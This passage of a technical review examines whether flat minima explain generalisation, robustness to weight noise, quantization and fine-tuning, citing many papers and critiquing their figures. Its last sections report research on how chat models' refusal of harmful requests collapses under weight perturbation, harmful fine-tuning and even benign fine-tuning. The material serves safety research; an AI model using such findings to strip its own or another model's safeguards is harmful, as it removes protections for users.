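| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Values as different as 0.30 and −0.36 |
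| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without normalized output scores |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and BERT is a language model. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The results were weak even though the models' error rates varied widely. The ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The BERT copies differed only in their random seed and did about equally well on MNLI, but their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95% on one set of sentences designed so that simple shortcuts do not work. Sharpness barely predicted which copies would fail.

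The learning rate can reverse the expected pattern, so that sharper networks do better on new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested fine-tuned CLIP networks on drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. The networks fine-tuned with a low learning rate were sharper but did better, because they kept more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. Sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises when a ResNet is trained from scratch, but there a high learning rate can lower test error instead of raising it.

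Andriushchenko and colleagues also checked whether the ImageNet networks were too far from a minimum. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they kept only networks with at most 1% training error and compared 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks tended to have lower test error. This pattern did not hold when they pooled the groups, and it was not strong in vision transformers even within a group. Adaptive sharpness does not account for some symmetries of attention heads, so a better measure might improve the transformer results. Those symmetries would not explain the pooled ResNet results, because ResNets have no attention heads.

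The right measure may depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this for a linear model whose coefficients β are products of pairs of weights, with inputs scaled so that the calculation is exact. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is the largest one. Compare the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5):

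| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

Low average-case sharpness is the better sign of good performance on new data when the true rule uses only a few inputs, and low worst-case sharpness is better when the rule uses all of them about equally. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires knowing something about the true rule in advance. Even when average-case sharpness was the right choice, on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, its correlation with test loss was only about 0.8.

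### Flattest networks that memorise

A weaker claim could still hold. Perhaps some sharp networks generalise, but all of the flattest ones do too. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this on a task simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of numbers that are all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and studied four versions of a small ReLU network with one hidden layer. In their experiments, inputs had 30 numbers, training used 100 examples, and SAM worked on one example at a time:

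| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Biases matter because they let a hidden unit respond to a single input. If a unit's weights equal a training input, the weighted sum is 30 for that input and at most 28 for any other, so with a bias of −29 the unit responds only to that input. A network with one such unit per training example gets all 100 examples right and outputs zero on the other billion or so possible inputs. Without a bias, every unit with non-zero weights responds to at least a quarter of all inputs, so the network cannot memorise examples this way.

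The memorising network is also as flat as any solution can be. When the training error is zero and the loss is squared error, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. For this task, the trace cannot fall below 4√31, or about 22.3. Both the memorising network and a network with four active units that computes the right answer on every input reach that minimum, so the trace does not distinguish them.

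In the experiments with biases, SAM found flatter solutions than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but these solutions did much worse on new inputs. Their test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 passes through the data. With simplified layer normalization, which divides the hidden layer's activity by its overall size, memorising solutions are again among the flattest, yet SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues conclude that something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to this network, but they don't know what. These results rule out a general law that the flattest solutions generalise, but they come from tiny networks on an artificial task, so they provide little evidence of how often flat solutions fail in practice.

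### Sharper networks that do better

Image classifiers can also become much sharper as they improve. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained networks from the same starting weights, on the same data order, with and without common aids to generalisation. The averages for ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 were:

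| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The best network was more than a hundred times sharper than the worst. The baseline was also the flattest by two other measures. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, however, SAM alone made networks slightly flatter.

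Part of this pattern probably comes from the loss function. Cross-entropy has very little curvature once a classifier is almost certain of every training answer. The baseline networks fitted every training image, while those trained with augmentation did not, so they were probably less certain. Low sharpness in the baseline may therefore reflect confidence on the training set, which need not carry over to new images. Even so, anyone using raw sharpness as a warning of poor generalisation would have flagged the best networks.

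Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer another explanation, that sharpness reflects how tightly the learned function has to fit. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, yet sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. When they gave the points random labels instead, sharpness rose far more and test accuracy generally fell. A sharp minimum can therefore come from memorising or from a correct boundary that passes through a narrow gap. Confidence could again contribute, since every network in the ring experiment trained for the same 300 epochs and narrower gaps are harder to fit.

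Measuring volume leads to a similar conclusion without using the Hessian. In experiments published in 2025, researchers trained networks on larger and larger subsets of MNIST, then measured how far the weights could move in random directions before the loss on a fixed set of 60 images crossed a threshold. All the networks had almost zero loss on those 60 images. The network trained on only those images had the largest volume but generalised worse than the networks trained on more data. When the loss was measured on 600 images instead, the network trained on those 600 had the largest volume. Extra data seems to shrink the large regions of poor solutions until the regions of better solutions are the largest left.

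Some results from the same experiments fit the older view. Adding wrongly labelled images led to small volumes and poor test accuracy, and when the researchers varied the batch size, larger volumes went with better test accuracy. The direction of the relationship therefore depended on what they changed. The evidence supports only a limited claim about flatness, that among networks sharing an architecture, a dataset and most training settings, the flatter ones often do better. Even this claim has exceptions, such as Kaur's large-batch runs, and it gives no reason to prefer the flatter of two networks trained in different ways.

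### Degeneracy and Bayesian error

Singular learning theory (SLT) makes a different claim, in which curvature plays no part. It concerns Bayesian learning, which does not settle on one setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Watanabe proved that as the number of examples n grows, the expected error of these predictions exceeds its floor by about

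λ/n

Here KL divergence measures the error, and λ is the learning coefficient at the most degenerate of the best weight settings. The formula agrees with the earlier calculation for a single weight, where λ is 1/2 and the excess was 1/(2n) at any curvature. A regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500, so with 100,000 examples its expected excess is 0.005. A singular model with the same number of weights but λ = 50 has an expected excess of 0.0005, so counting weights overstates how much a degenerate model will overfit.

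A trained network has a single setting of the weights, closer to one random draw from the Bayesian learner's distribution than to the average. For such a draw, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the excess as (λ + ν)/n. The extra term ν, the singular fluctuation, depends on how much the log-probabilities of individual examples vary between draws. A low λ alone therefore does not guarantee a low error, even in theory.

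Joar Skalse attacked the step from this theorem to real networks in *my criticism of singular learning theory* (2023). Neural networks can fit random labels, so among the functions that fit a training set, many generalise badly. Skalse holds that explaining why training finds a good one requires showing that networks favour simple functions, and that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. His example is a model with 15 weights:

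f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and the answer 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Producing the constant 1 constrains five weights, while producing x⁴ constrains only θ₁ and leaves many ways to keep the other terms at zero. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient and that this model would favour it, although the constant 1 is intuitively the simplest function.

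The details need correcting, but the correction doesn't restore the link with simplicity. If the data cover enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, however many weights it multiplies together. All five functions then have λ = 5/2 at their most degenerate settings, but their multiplicity falls from 11 for x⁴ to 7 for the constant 1. The volume of good weights therefore shrinks more slowly near x⁴ than near 1, by a factor of (log 1/ε)⁴, so the model is still biased towards x⁴ once the tolerance ε is small enough. The lookup-table example from Lau and colleagues supports Skalse's point more directly, because there the more complicated function has the lower λ.

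Murfet replied that λ measures how efficiently a particular model can represent a function with increasing precision, and was never meant to measure the function's simplicity independently of the model. He also separated two questions that discussions of SLT often conflate. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all, which he thinks SLT comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the kinds of data people care about. Murfet agreed that SLT does not yet answer the second question, and Skalse said this was exactly his criticism.

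Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam disputed another part of the post, the complaint that SLT ignores how a model turns weights into functions. The coefficient λ depends on that mapping, as well as on the prior and the true distribution, so Skalse could change the favoured function by changing the formula. Forré regards λ/n as a satisfying result about how Bayesian learners generalise when they have a great deal of data. But most people who train networks use gradient descent and want to know about finite datasets.

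It is also unclear how much data the formula needs. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in models with many weights, the formula's errors on finite data could be enormous, perhaps growing exponentially with the number of weights. The formula also requires exact degeneracy in the limit. With the nearly degenerate loss u⁴ + 0.000001u², a Bayesian learner would not follow the formula until it had roughly 10¹² data points.

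Watanabe's theorem about Bayesian learners with enough data still holds. Using it to explain why trained networks generalise also requires assuming that neural networks can represent the functions behind real data with low λ. Skalse thinks this is probably true, but argues that anyone who accepts it no longer needs SLT to explain generalisation. He and Murfet expect SLT to be more useful for studying abrupt changes during training.

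## Robustness to weight noise and compression

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in loss under Gaussian weight noise, so a network that is sharper by this measure is by definition less robust to that noise. For small noise, the mean rise is about half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian.

The definition does not establish whether curvature measured with tiny weight changes predicts the effect of larger ones, or whether a network that tolerates weight noise on its training data also tolerates it on new data.

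### From small steps to large ones

Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images, and again with batches of 1,024. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 0.19 for the small-batch network and 2.24 for the large-batch one. Johannsen then added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured how much the training loss rose, as a percentage of each network's own loss without noise:

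| Noise σ | Batches of 1,024 | Batches of 32 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 11.8% | 3.3% | 3.6 |
| 0.002 | 52.3% | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | 1,932% | 158% | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 46,205% | 5,354% | 8.6 |

The flatter network did better at every noise level, but curvature does not explain how much the loss rose. If the loss were quadratic, doubling the noise would quadruple the rise, but going from 0.005 to 0.01 multiplied the small-batch network's rise by 34. The large-batch network stopped behaving quadratically at a lower noise level. Its rise grew 37-fold between 0.002 and 0.005, where a quadratic would give about sixfold. At 0.005 the two networks' rises differ by a factor of 12, close to the ratio of their largest eigenvalues. This is probably a coincidence, because the effect of random noise depends on the trace of the Hessian, not its largest eigenvalue,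 and the large-batch network's loss was no longer quadratic at that noise level.

The percentages also depend on the starting loss. A rise of 0.001 is 1,000% of a loss of 0.0001 but only 100% of a loss of 0.001, so a network that fits its training data more closely can look more fragile. The comparison covers one pair of networks with about 814,000 weights each. Johannsen also raised the learning rate along with the batch size. Both networks used batch normalization, which allows a layer's weights to shrink without changing the output, and noise of a fixed size does more damage when the weights are smaller.

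Curvature at a single point can also fail to reveal a steep rise in loss a short distance away. Suppose a one-weight loss is zero when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, and rises with a slope of 100 outside that range. The curvature at w = 0 is zero. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.05 does not change the loss, but moving it to 0.2 raises the loss by 10. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) constructs a two-weight example of this kind, in which the rounding chosen using the Hessian has a higher loss than another available rounding. Making the landscape steeper increases the difference in loss between the two roundings but does not change the Hessian at the trained weights.

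### From training data to test data

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, wanted classifiers that would work on analogue chips, which store weights imprecisely. They compared ordinary training with two methods meant to find flat minima. One adds random noise to the weights at each training step, and the other is SAM, which perturbs the weights in the uphill direction. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tested them with Gaussian noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives test accuracy at the best setting of each method, averaged over three trained networks and, where there is noise, ten noise samples for each:

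| Test noise σ | Ordinary training | Random-noise training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

SAM's lead at low noise came mostly from its higher accuracy before noise was added. At a test noise of 0.02, the best SAM networks lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the best networks trained with random noise lost 1.0. At high noise, random-noise training was clearly better than SAM. Jacobson and colleagues trace this weakness of SAM to large uphill steps early in training, which push the weights into flat regions where the gradient is too small for learning to continue. Gradually increasing the perturbation raised accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 to 60.2% for SAM and 65.3% for random-noise training.

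The same pattern appeared in simulations of two kinds of analogue memory. With the more precise kind, SAM reached 80.3% and random-noise training 79.0%. With the other kind, whose errors were about ten times larger, SAM reached 68.4% and random-noise training 74.0%.

Networks that tolerated weight noise better on training images did not always tolerate it better on new ones. Jacobson and colleagues tested two sets of TinyImageNet networks at a noise level of 0.05. Those trained with a noise level of 0.04 classified 82.0% of training images and 48.8% of test images correctly, while those trained at 0.08 classified 68.5% and 54.3% correctly. In general, the best training noise was larger than the noise the network would face. A PAC-Bayes bound gives one possible reason, since more training noise lowers the bound's penalty term even as it raises the training loss.

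Slices of the CIFAR-100 loss surface suggested the same mismatch. Training with random noise at 0.05 produced a flatter minimum on the training data than SAM did at any of three strengths, but two of the three SAM networks had flatter surfaces on the test data. Slices can be misleading, but Jacobson and colleagues also measured the average rise in loss directly. This rise was almost always larger on test data than on training data, and late in training it often grew on test data while shrinking on training data. Their accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because they chose when to stop each run by its accuracy under noise on the test set.

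### Quantization and factorisation

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. A b-bit grid has at most 2^b values. If the grid spacing is Δ, rounding moves a weight by at most Δ/2. When the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, their variance is Δ²/12 and the expected rise in loss is about Δ²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing, so the expected rise roughly quadruples.

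Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The usual method splits the matrix into components ordered by size (its singular values) and discards the smallest. Keeping 100 components of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes about 200,000 numbers instead of a million. Discarding components removes whole directions from the matrix, so the error is not random, and even a small component can matter to the loss.

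The Hessian alone can predict the damage only if the gradient is close to zero, the rounding errors are small and they don't push any input to the activation function across a kink. *VisionMX* (2026) points out that training does not by itself guarantee a zero gradient.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, tested whether a second-order approximation could predict how much rounding raises the loss of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.100. The approximation's gradient term predicted a rise of 0.0009, and its curvature term was slightly negative. The researchers concluded that the rounded weights were too far from the original ones for the approximation to work.

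Their measurements point to a different cause. Hu and colleagues also moved the weights only part of the way to their rounded values. Subtracting the gradient term from each measured rise, and dividing by the square of the fraction moved, gives:

| Fraction of the way | Measured rise | Remainder ÷ fraction² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000181 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.000273 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.091 |
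| 1 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The last column would be constant if the loss followed a parabola, and it is nearly constant. Curvature measured from a step 1% of the way along this path would have predicted the full rise to within 10%. The error therefore seems to come from how Hu and colleagues estimated the curvature. They used products of gradients, with a minus sign that makes the estimate negative. Even with the sign reversed, the estimate is more than a thousand times too small, perhaps because averaging gradients over many tokens before multiplying them cancels most of their variation.

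In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded the weights of all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by 12.7% at step 77,000 and by 517% at the final step, although perplexity without rounding had risen only from 33.4 to 35.3 between those steps. With 8-bit rounding, the increase stayed below 1% throughout training. Armstrong concludes that flatness does not protect a network from coarse rounding, and that the mechanism must be specific to 4-bit rounding.

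However, the 8-bit damage also grew over the same steps, from 0.11% to 0.79%. Across the same range of weights, the values on a 4-bit grid are about 17 times as far apart as those on an 8-bit grid, so on a parabolic loss curve 4-bit rounding would raise the loss about 290 times as much. From step 77,000 on, Armstrong's figures give ratios between about 110 and 230. Some shortfall is expected because the 4-bit method fitted a separate grid to each group of 128 weights, which narrows the spacing. This pattern could arise either because the landscape was getting sharper or because the weights were spreading out. None of Armstrong's five main findings is a measurement of curvature, so they do not establish that the landscape was flat when the network became fragile.

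Training for flatness has given only modest protection against 4-bit rounding. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares several optimizers on Pythia-70M. Adding SAM to AdamW reduced the rise in perplexity from rounding from 11.1% to about 10.4%, and making Muon sharpness-aware reduced it from 11.0% to 10.2%. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not benefit from sharpness-aware training, and its networks degraded the most. The choice of optimizer mattered more than whether training was sharpness-aware.

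### Description length and the LLC

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects compression to degeneracy through the minimum description length principle, under which a better model allows a shorter description of the data. The paper uses a two-part code, in which the sender first describes a setting of the model's parameters, then sends the data in a code based on that model's predictions.

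A rough description of the model is short, but makes the data more expensive to send. If the model is within ε of the best one, each of the n examples costs about ε extra, or nε in total. Describing the model costs −log V(ε), where V(ε) is the share of weight space that is good to within ε. This is about λ log(1/ε), because V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ. Making ε proportional to 1/n keeps the extra cost of the data bounded, and the cost of describing the model becomes λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code has a total excess length of

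λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is the multiplicity. With a million examples, a regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500 and pays about 10,000 bits. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 pays about 1,000. Curvature affects only the bounded term.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can match their true distribution exactly. The sender and receiver must also already share a list of candidate distributions and know how much weight space each one occupies, so the theorem does not provide a method for compressing a network.

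To get from this code to ordinary quantization, Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume about h^d. Setting this equal to the volume of the good region gives a requirement of about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per weight

However, a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region. Suppose the loss is u² and a second weight v is free to vary over a range of length 1. For a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the good region is a strip 0.02 wide and 1 long. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.14, so rounding could move u by 0.07 and raise the loss to 0.005, fifty times the tolerance. An ordinary grid uses as many bits for v as for u, so it cannot take full advantage of the free direction.

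The formula also gives unrealistic numbers for the experiments. Urdshals and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, so log₂(1/ε) is 1, and their LLC estimates were in the hundreds. For a model with 160 million weights, an LLC of 500 would imply about 0.000003 bits per weight. The researchers consider their LLC estimates unrealistic in absolute terms, so the experiments can test only the trend.

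### Compressibility in the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that kept the rise in loss below 0.5, after choosing the grid's range to minimise the damage. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed finer grids. Within each model, a linear fit to this relation had an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded some checkpoints at the ends of the curves.

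The relation between LLC and compressibility was looser for other kinds of compression. With factorisation, checkpoints with higher LLCs were mostly less compressible, but the curve for the largest model levelled off late in training. Checkpoints with higher LLCs also tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, probably because the scale of the weights changed during training. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

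The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities mostly rise during training. Plotting the required grid against the training step gives curves of a similar shape, and any other quantity that grew steadily during training might fit nearly as well. A harder test would be to compare networks at the same step that differ in LLC, or to check whether the LLC predicts compressibility better than the Hessian's trace does. Urdshals and colleagues left out the late checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable, but these could also have been informative, since most of the surge that Armstrong found in Pythia-160m comes after step 90,000.

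Compressibility and the LLC estimates also both measure how much the loss rises when the weights move, although Urdshals and colleagues call compressibility an independent check on the estimates. Their sampler used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and at those settings a direction with a curvature h well below 10 adds about 0.05h to the estimate. If most of a network's curvature were spread over such directions, the estimated LLC would be close to 0.05 times the trace of the Hessian. The trace also determines the damage from small random rounding errors, so the LLC estimates and compressibility would then be correlated almost automatically.

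The LLC estimate and the damage from rounding differ more in steep directions. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 adds only about twice as much to the LLC estimate as one with a curvature of 10, but rounding along it does 100 times as much damage. The sampler also follows gradients, while rounding depends only on where the grid points lie. The agreement between the two measurements is therefore good evidence that LLC estimates reflect sensitivity to weight changes, even in models with billions of weights, but much weaker evidence that they measure degeneracy in the theorem's sense.

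### Wider networks

Making a network wider can make its loss landscape look flatter. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, moved trained image classifiers in a random direction by the distance between two separately trained networks. This move barely affected the accuracy of modestly wider networks.

Much of the effect comes from keeping the total length of the perturbation fixed. A perturbation of length 10 changes each weight by about 0.01 in a network with a million weights, but by only 0.001 in one with 100 million. Hardware noise does not weaken in this way as the number of weights grows. In the experiments by Jacobson and colleagues, where noise depended on the size of the weights, doubling the width of a network trained with random noise raised its accuracy at a noise level of 0.07 from 59.1% to 66.2%, but widening it by another half brought no further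 gain.

Ito and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two wide networks can cause little loss of accuracy, even when the networks were trained from different random starts and their hidden units were not matched up first. With VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the averaged network was 1.3 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the two originals. With ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the gap was 2.7 points.

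Flatness does not seem to explain this, even though the average lies between two points in wide, flat regions. Moving a network's weights randomly left the activity of its hidden layers almost unchanged, while the activity of two separately trained networks the same distance apart differed much more. The averaged network's loss was also too high until Ito and colleagues rescaled its output scores, whereas flatness would predict a low loss without rescaling.

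Ito and colleagues explain both facts by the structure of the weights. In a wide network trained with enough weight decay, each layer responds to only a few directions of its input, and two separately trained networks use directions that hardly overlap, so the averaged network can carry out both computations side by side. Averaging halves each network's contribution at every layer, so after four layers without normalization the outputs are one sixteenth of the sum of the original outputs and need rescaling. When they reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, the two networks' directions interfered with each other, and averaging wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks no longer worked well.

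## Robustness of language models to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model, for example to follow instructions or write code, often damages abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. Write Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If the gradient of the original loss is close to zero and the change is small, then, as Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*,

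rise in the original loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × (curvature in the direction of Δ)

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new loss, so it can encounter much higher curvature than random noise does. A model whose loss landscape is flat in nearly every direction can therefore still forget quickly, as in the imaginary landscape with ten steep directions.

### Basins in random directions

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. The models kept refusing within a region around their original weights, which Peng and colleagues called a safety basin, but their safety collapsed abruptly outside it. They also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages a model's safety over random perturbations of up to half the size of its weights. The unperturbed models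 all complied with at most 2.5% of requests, yet their VISAGE scores differed, and models with higher scores stayed safer after fine-tuning. Four models are too few to show how well VISAGE predicts safety after fine-tuning.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other abilities. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size on general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark), maths (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). Each score stayed nearly constant as the noise in the weights grew, then collapsed. Coding had a narrower basin than general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, and refusal had a narrower one in Mistral. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.88 on coding without noise, 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

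Basins also widened with model size. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-weight version had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's. Chen and colleagues measured width as noise per weight, so this pattern does not come from spreading a fixed total perturbation over more weights.

A few random directions might not represent billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test with 100,000 samples. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. At 0.02 the figure fell to 65%. The test resolves the doubt about sampling, but its guarantee doesn't cover the remaining directions, and a fine-tuning update could easily be one of them. If the scale is the same as in the coding results, a model at 0.01 would still refuse harmful requests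 but would have lost its ability to code. The paper is inconsistent about the scale, giving the noise level it uses for the safety guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

### Is the basin an effect of scoring?

Chen and colleagues find the flat floor when they score each answer as right or wrong. When they use likelihoods instead, the surface is smooth, with no sudden edge. Peng and colleagues had also found that capability declines gradually under noise, and Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of metric.

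Scoring alone can create a flat floor, because a model can steadily lose confidence in the right answer without its score changing. If a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and noise lowers this to 0.6, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51 but the model still picks the right answer. Its score changes only when the probability falls below one half, so at 0.49 it drops to zero.

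Chen and colleagues reply that the basin reflects more than this threshold. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one harmful request, added noise of 0.01 to the weights in nine different ways, and always took the most probable next token. The noise changed which tokens were most probable, so the wording of the answers changed, sometimes substantially, but every answer was still a refusal.

This reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the noise is too weak to change any token. But it rests on a single request, and a refusal is probably easier to preserve than a working program because it can take many forms. Grading by meaning also still applies a threshold, so although the basin accurately describes what users would see, it doesn't show that the underlying loss is flat.

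### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues found the worst direction by using gradients to search for the most harmful perturbation of the same length as the random noise. In that direction, every ability of every model had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted. The contrast between random and worst directions is the same as that between average-case and worst-case sharpness, but on a much larger scale.

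Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it, and moved the weights along each difference:

| Fine-tuned version | What happened along its direction |
|---|---|
| The developer's own long-context model | Much like a random direction |
| Trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | Narrower and steeper basin |
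| Trained on harmful examples | Safety collapsed quickly; other abilities survived |

The last row does not fit the paper's claim that harmful fine-tuning follows a nearly worst-case direction. Every ability fails along the worst direction, but only safety failed in that row, so a direction can be steep for one ability and flat for another. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern using gradients from programming examples. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from deliberately insecure code than along the gradient from secure code, while general knowledge survived about equally well along both. *AsFT* (2025) reports a related asymmetry in Llama-2-7B, which stayed safe over a much larger range along the direction of its safety training than along harmful directions.

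### What basin size guarantees

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a model. The theorem, which other researchers first developed for noisy inputs, concerns a model with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in its weights. Suppose its average score is p, on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance r, the average score of the new weights with the same noise is at least

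Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The reason is that the noise turns each model into a cloud of weight settings. If r is small compared with σ, the clouds before and after fine-tuning mostly overlap, so their average scores cannot differ much. In the worst case, the good settings all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A score of 0.9 puts the centre of the cloud 1.28σ inside that boundary, and fine-tuning heads straight for it.

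The theorem does not assume that the network is smooth or that the data are benign. But it applies to the average score of the noisy model, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to add noise to the fine-tuned weights too.

It is also extremely loose. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9 for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, which gives:

| Distance moved | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
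| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two Alpaca runs moved the weights by 0.25 and 3.14, and the developer's long-context version differs by 152. Even the run on harmful data, which moved the weights by 0.071, went far outside the range where the guarantee is meaningful. The basin would have to be about 800 times as wide to guarantee a score of 0.5 after a move of 3.14.

The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Noise of 0.003 in each of seven billion weights has a total length of about 251, but the theorem compares r with 0.003 because fine-tuning might move the weights entirely in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues note that most fine-tuned models lie within 251 of the original and count them as inside the basin. That comparison is based only on length, and the harmful run was thousands of times closer to the original than the noisy models were.

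### How benign training reaches steep directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few steep directions, since an unrelated update should mostly avoid them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can initially avoid these directions and later turn towards them.

Fine-tuning can damage performance on an old task even if it at first changes only weights that don't affect that task. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, the old task's loss is 500y², and the new task's loss is xy − x. At (0, 0), the new loss slopes only along x, so training at first doesn't change y. As x grows, the new loss starts to slope along y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, so the old loss has risen by about 125t⁴, and doubling the training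 time multiplies this increase by about 16.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that this fourth-power growth is a lower bound early in training, under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few steep directions, the first update must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then turn the training path towards them. The experiments support the first condition, but calculating the third required too much computation. The paper describes the collapse as "inevitable", which holds only when all three conditions are met.

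The same paper scores each update by how far it moves the model along the steep directions of the Fisher information for safe answers. The score separated most harmful datasets from benign ones in full fine-tuning of two small models. It did not clearly work with LoRA, a method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. The score uses the finished weight change, so a developer could use it as a warning before safety testing but not before fine-tuning.

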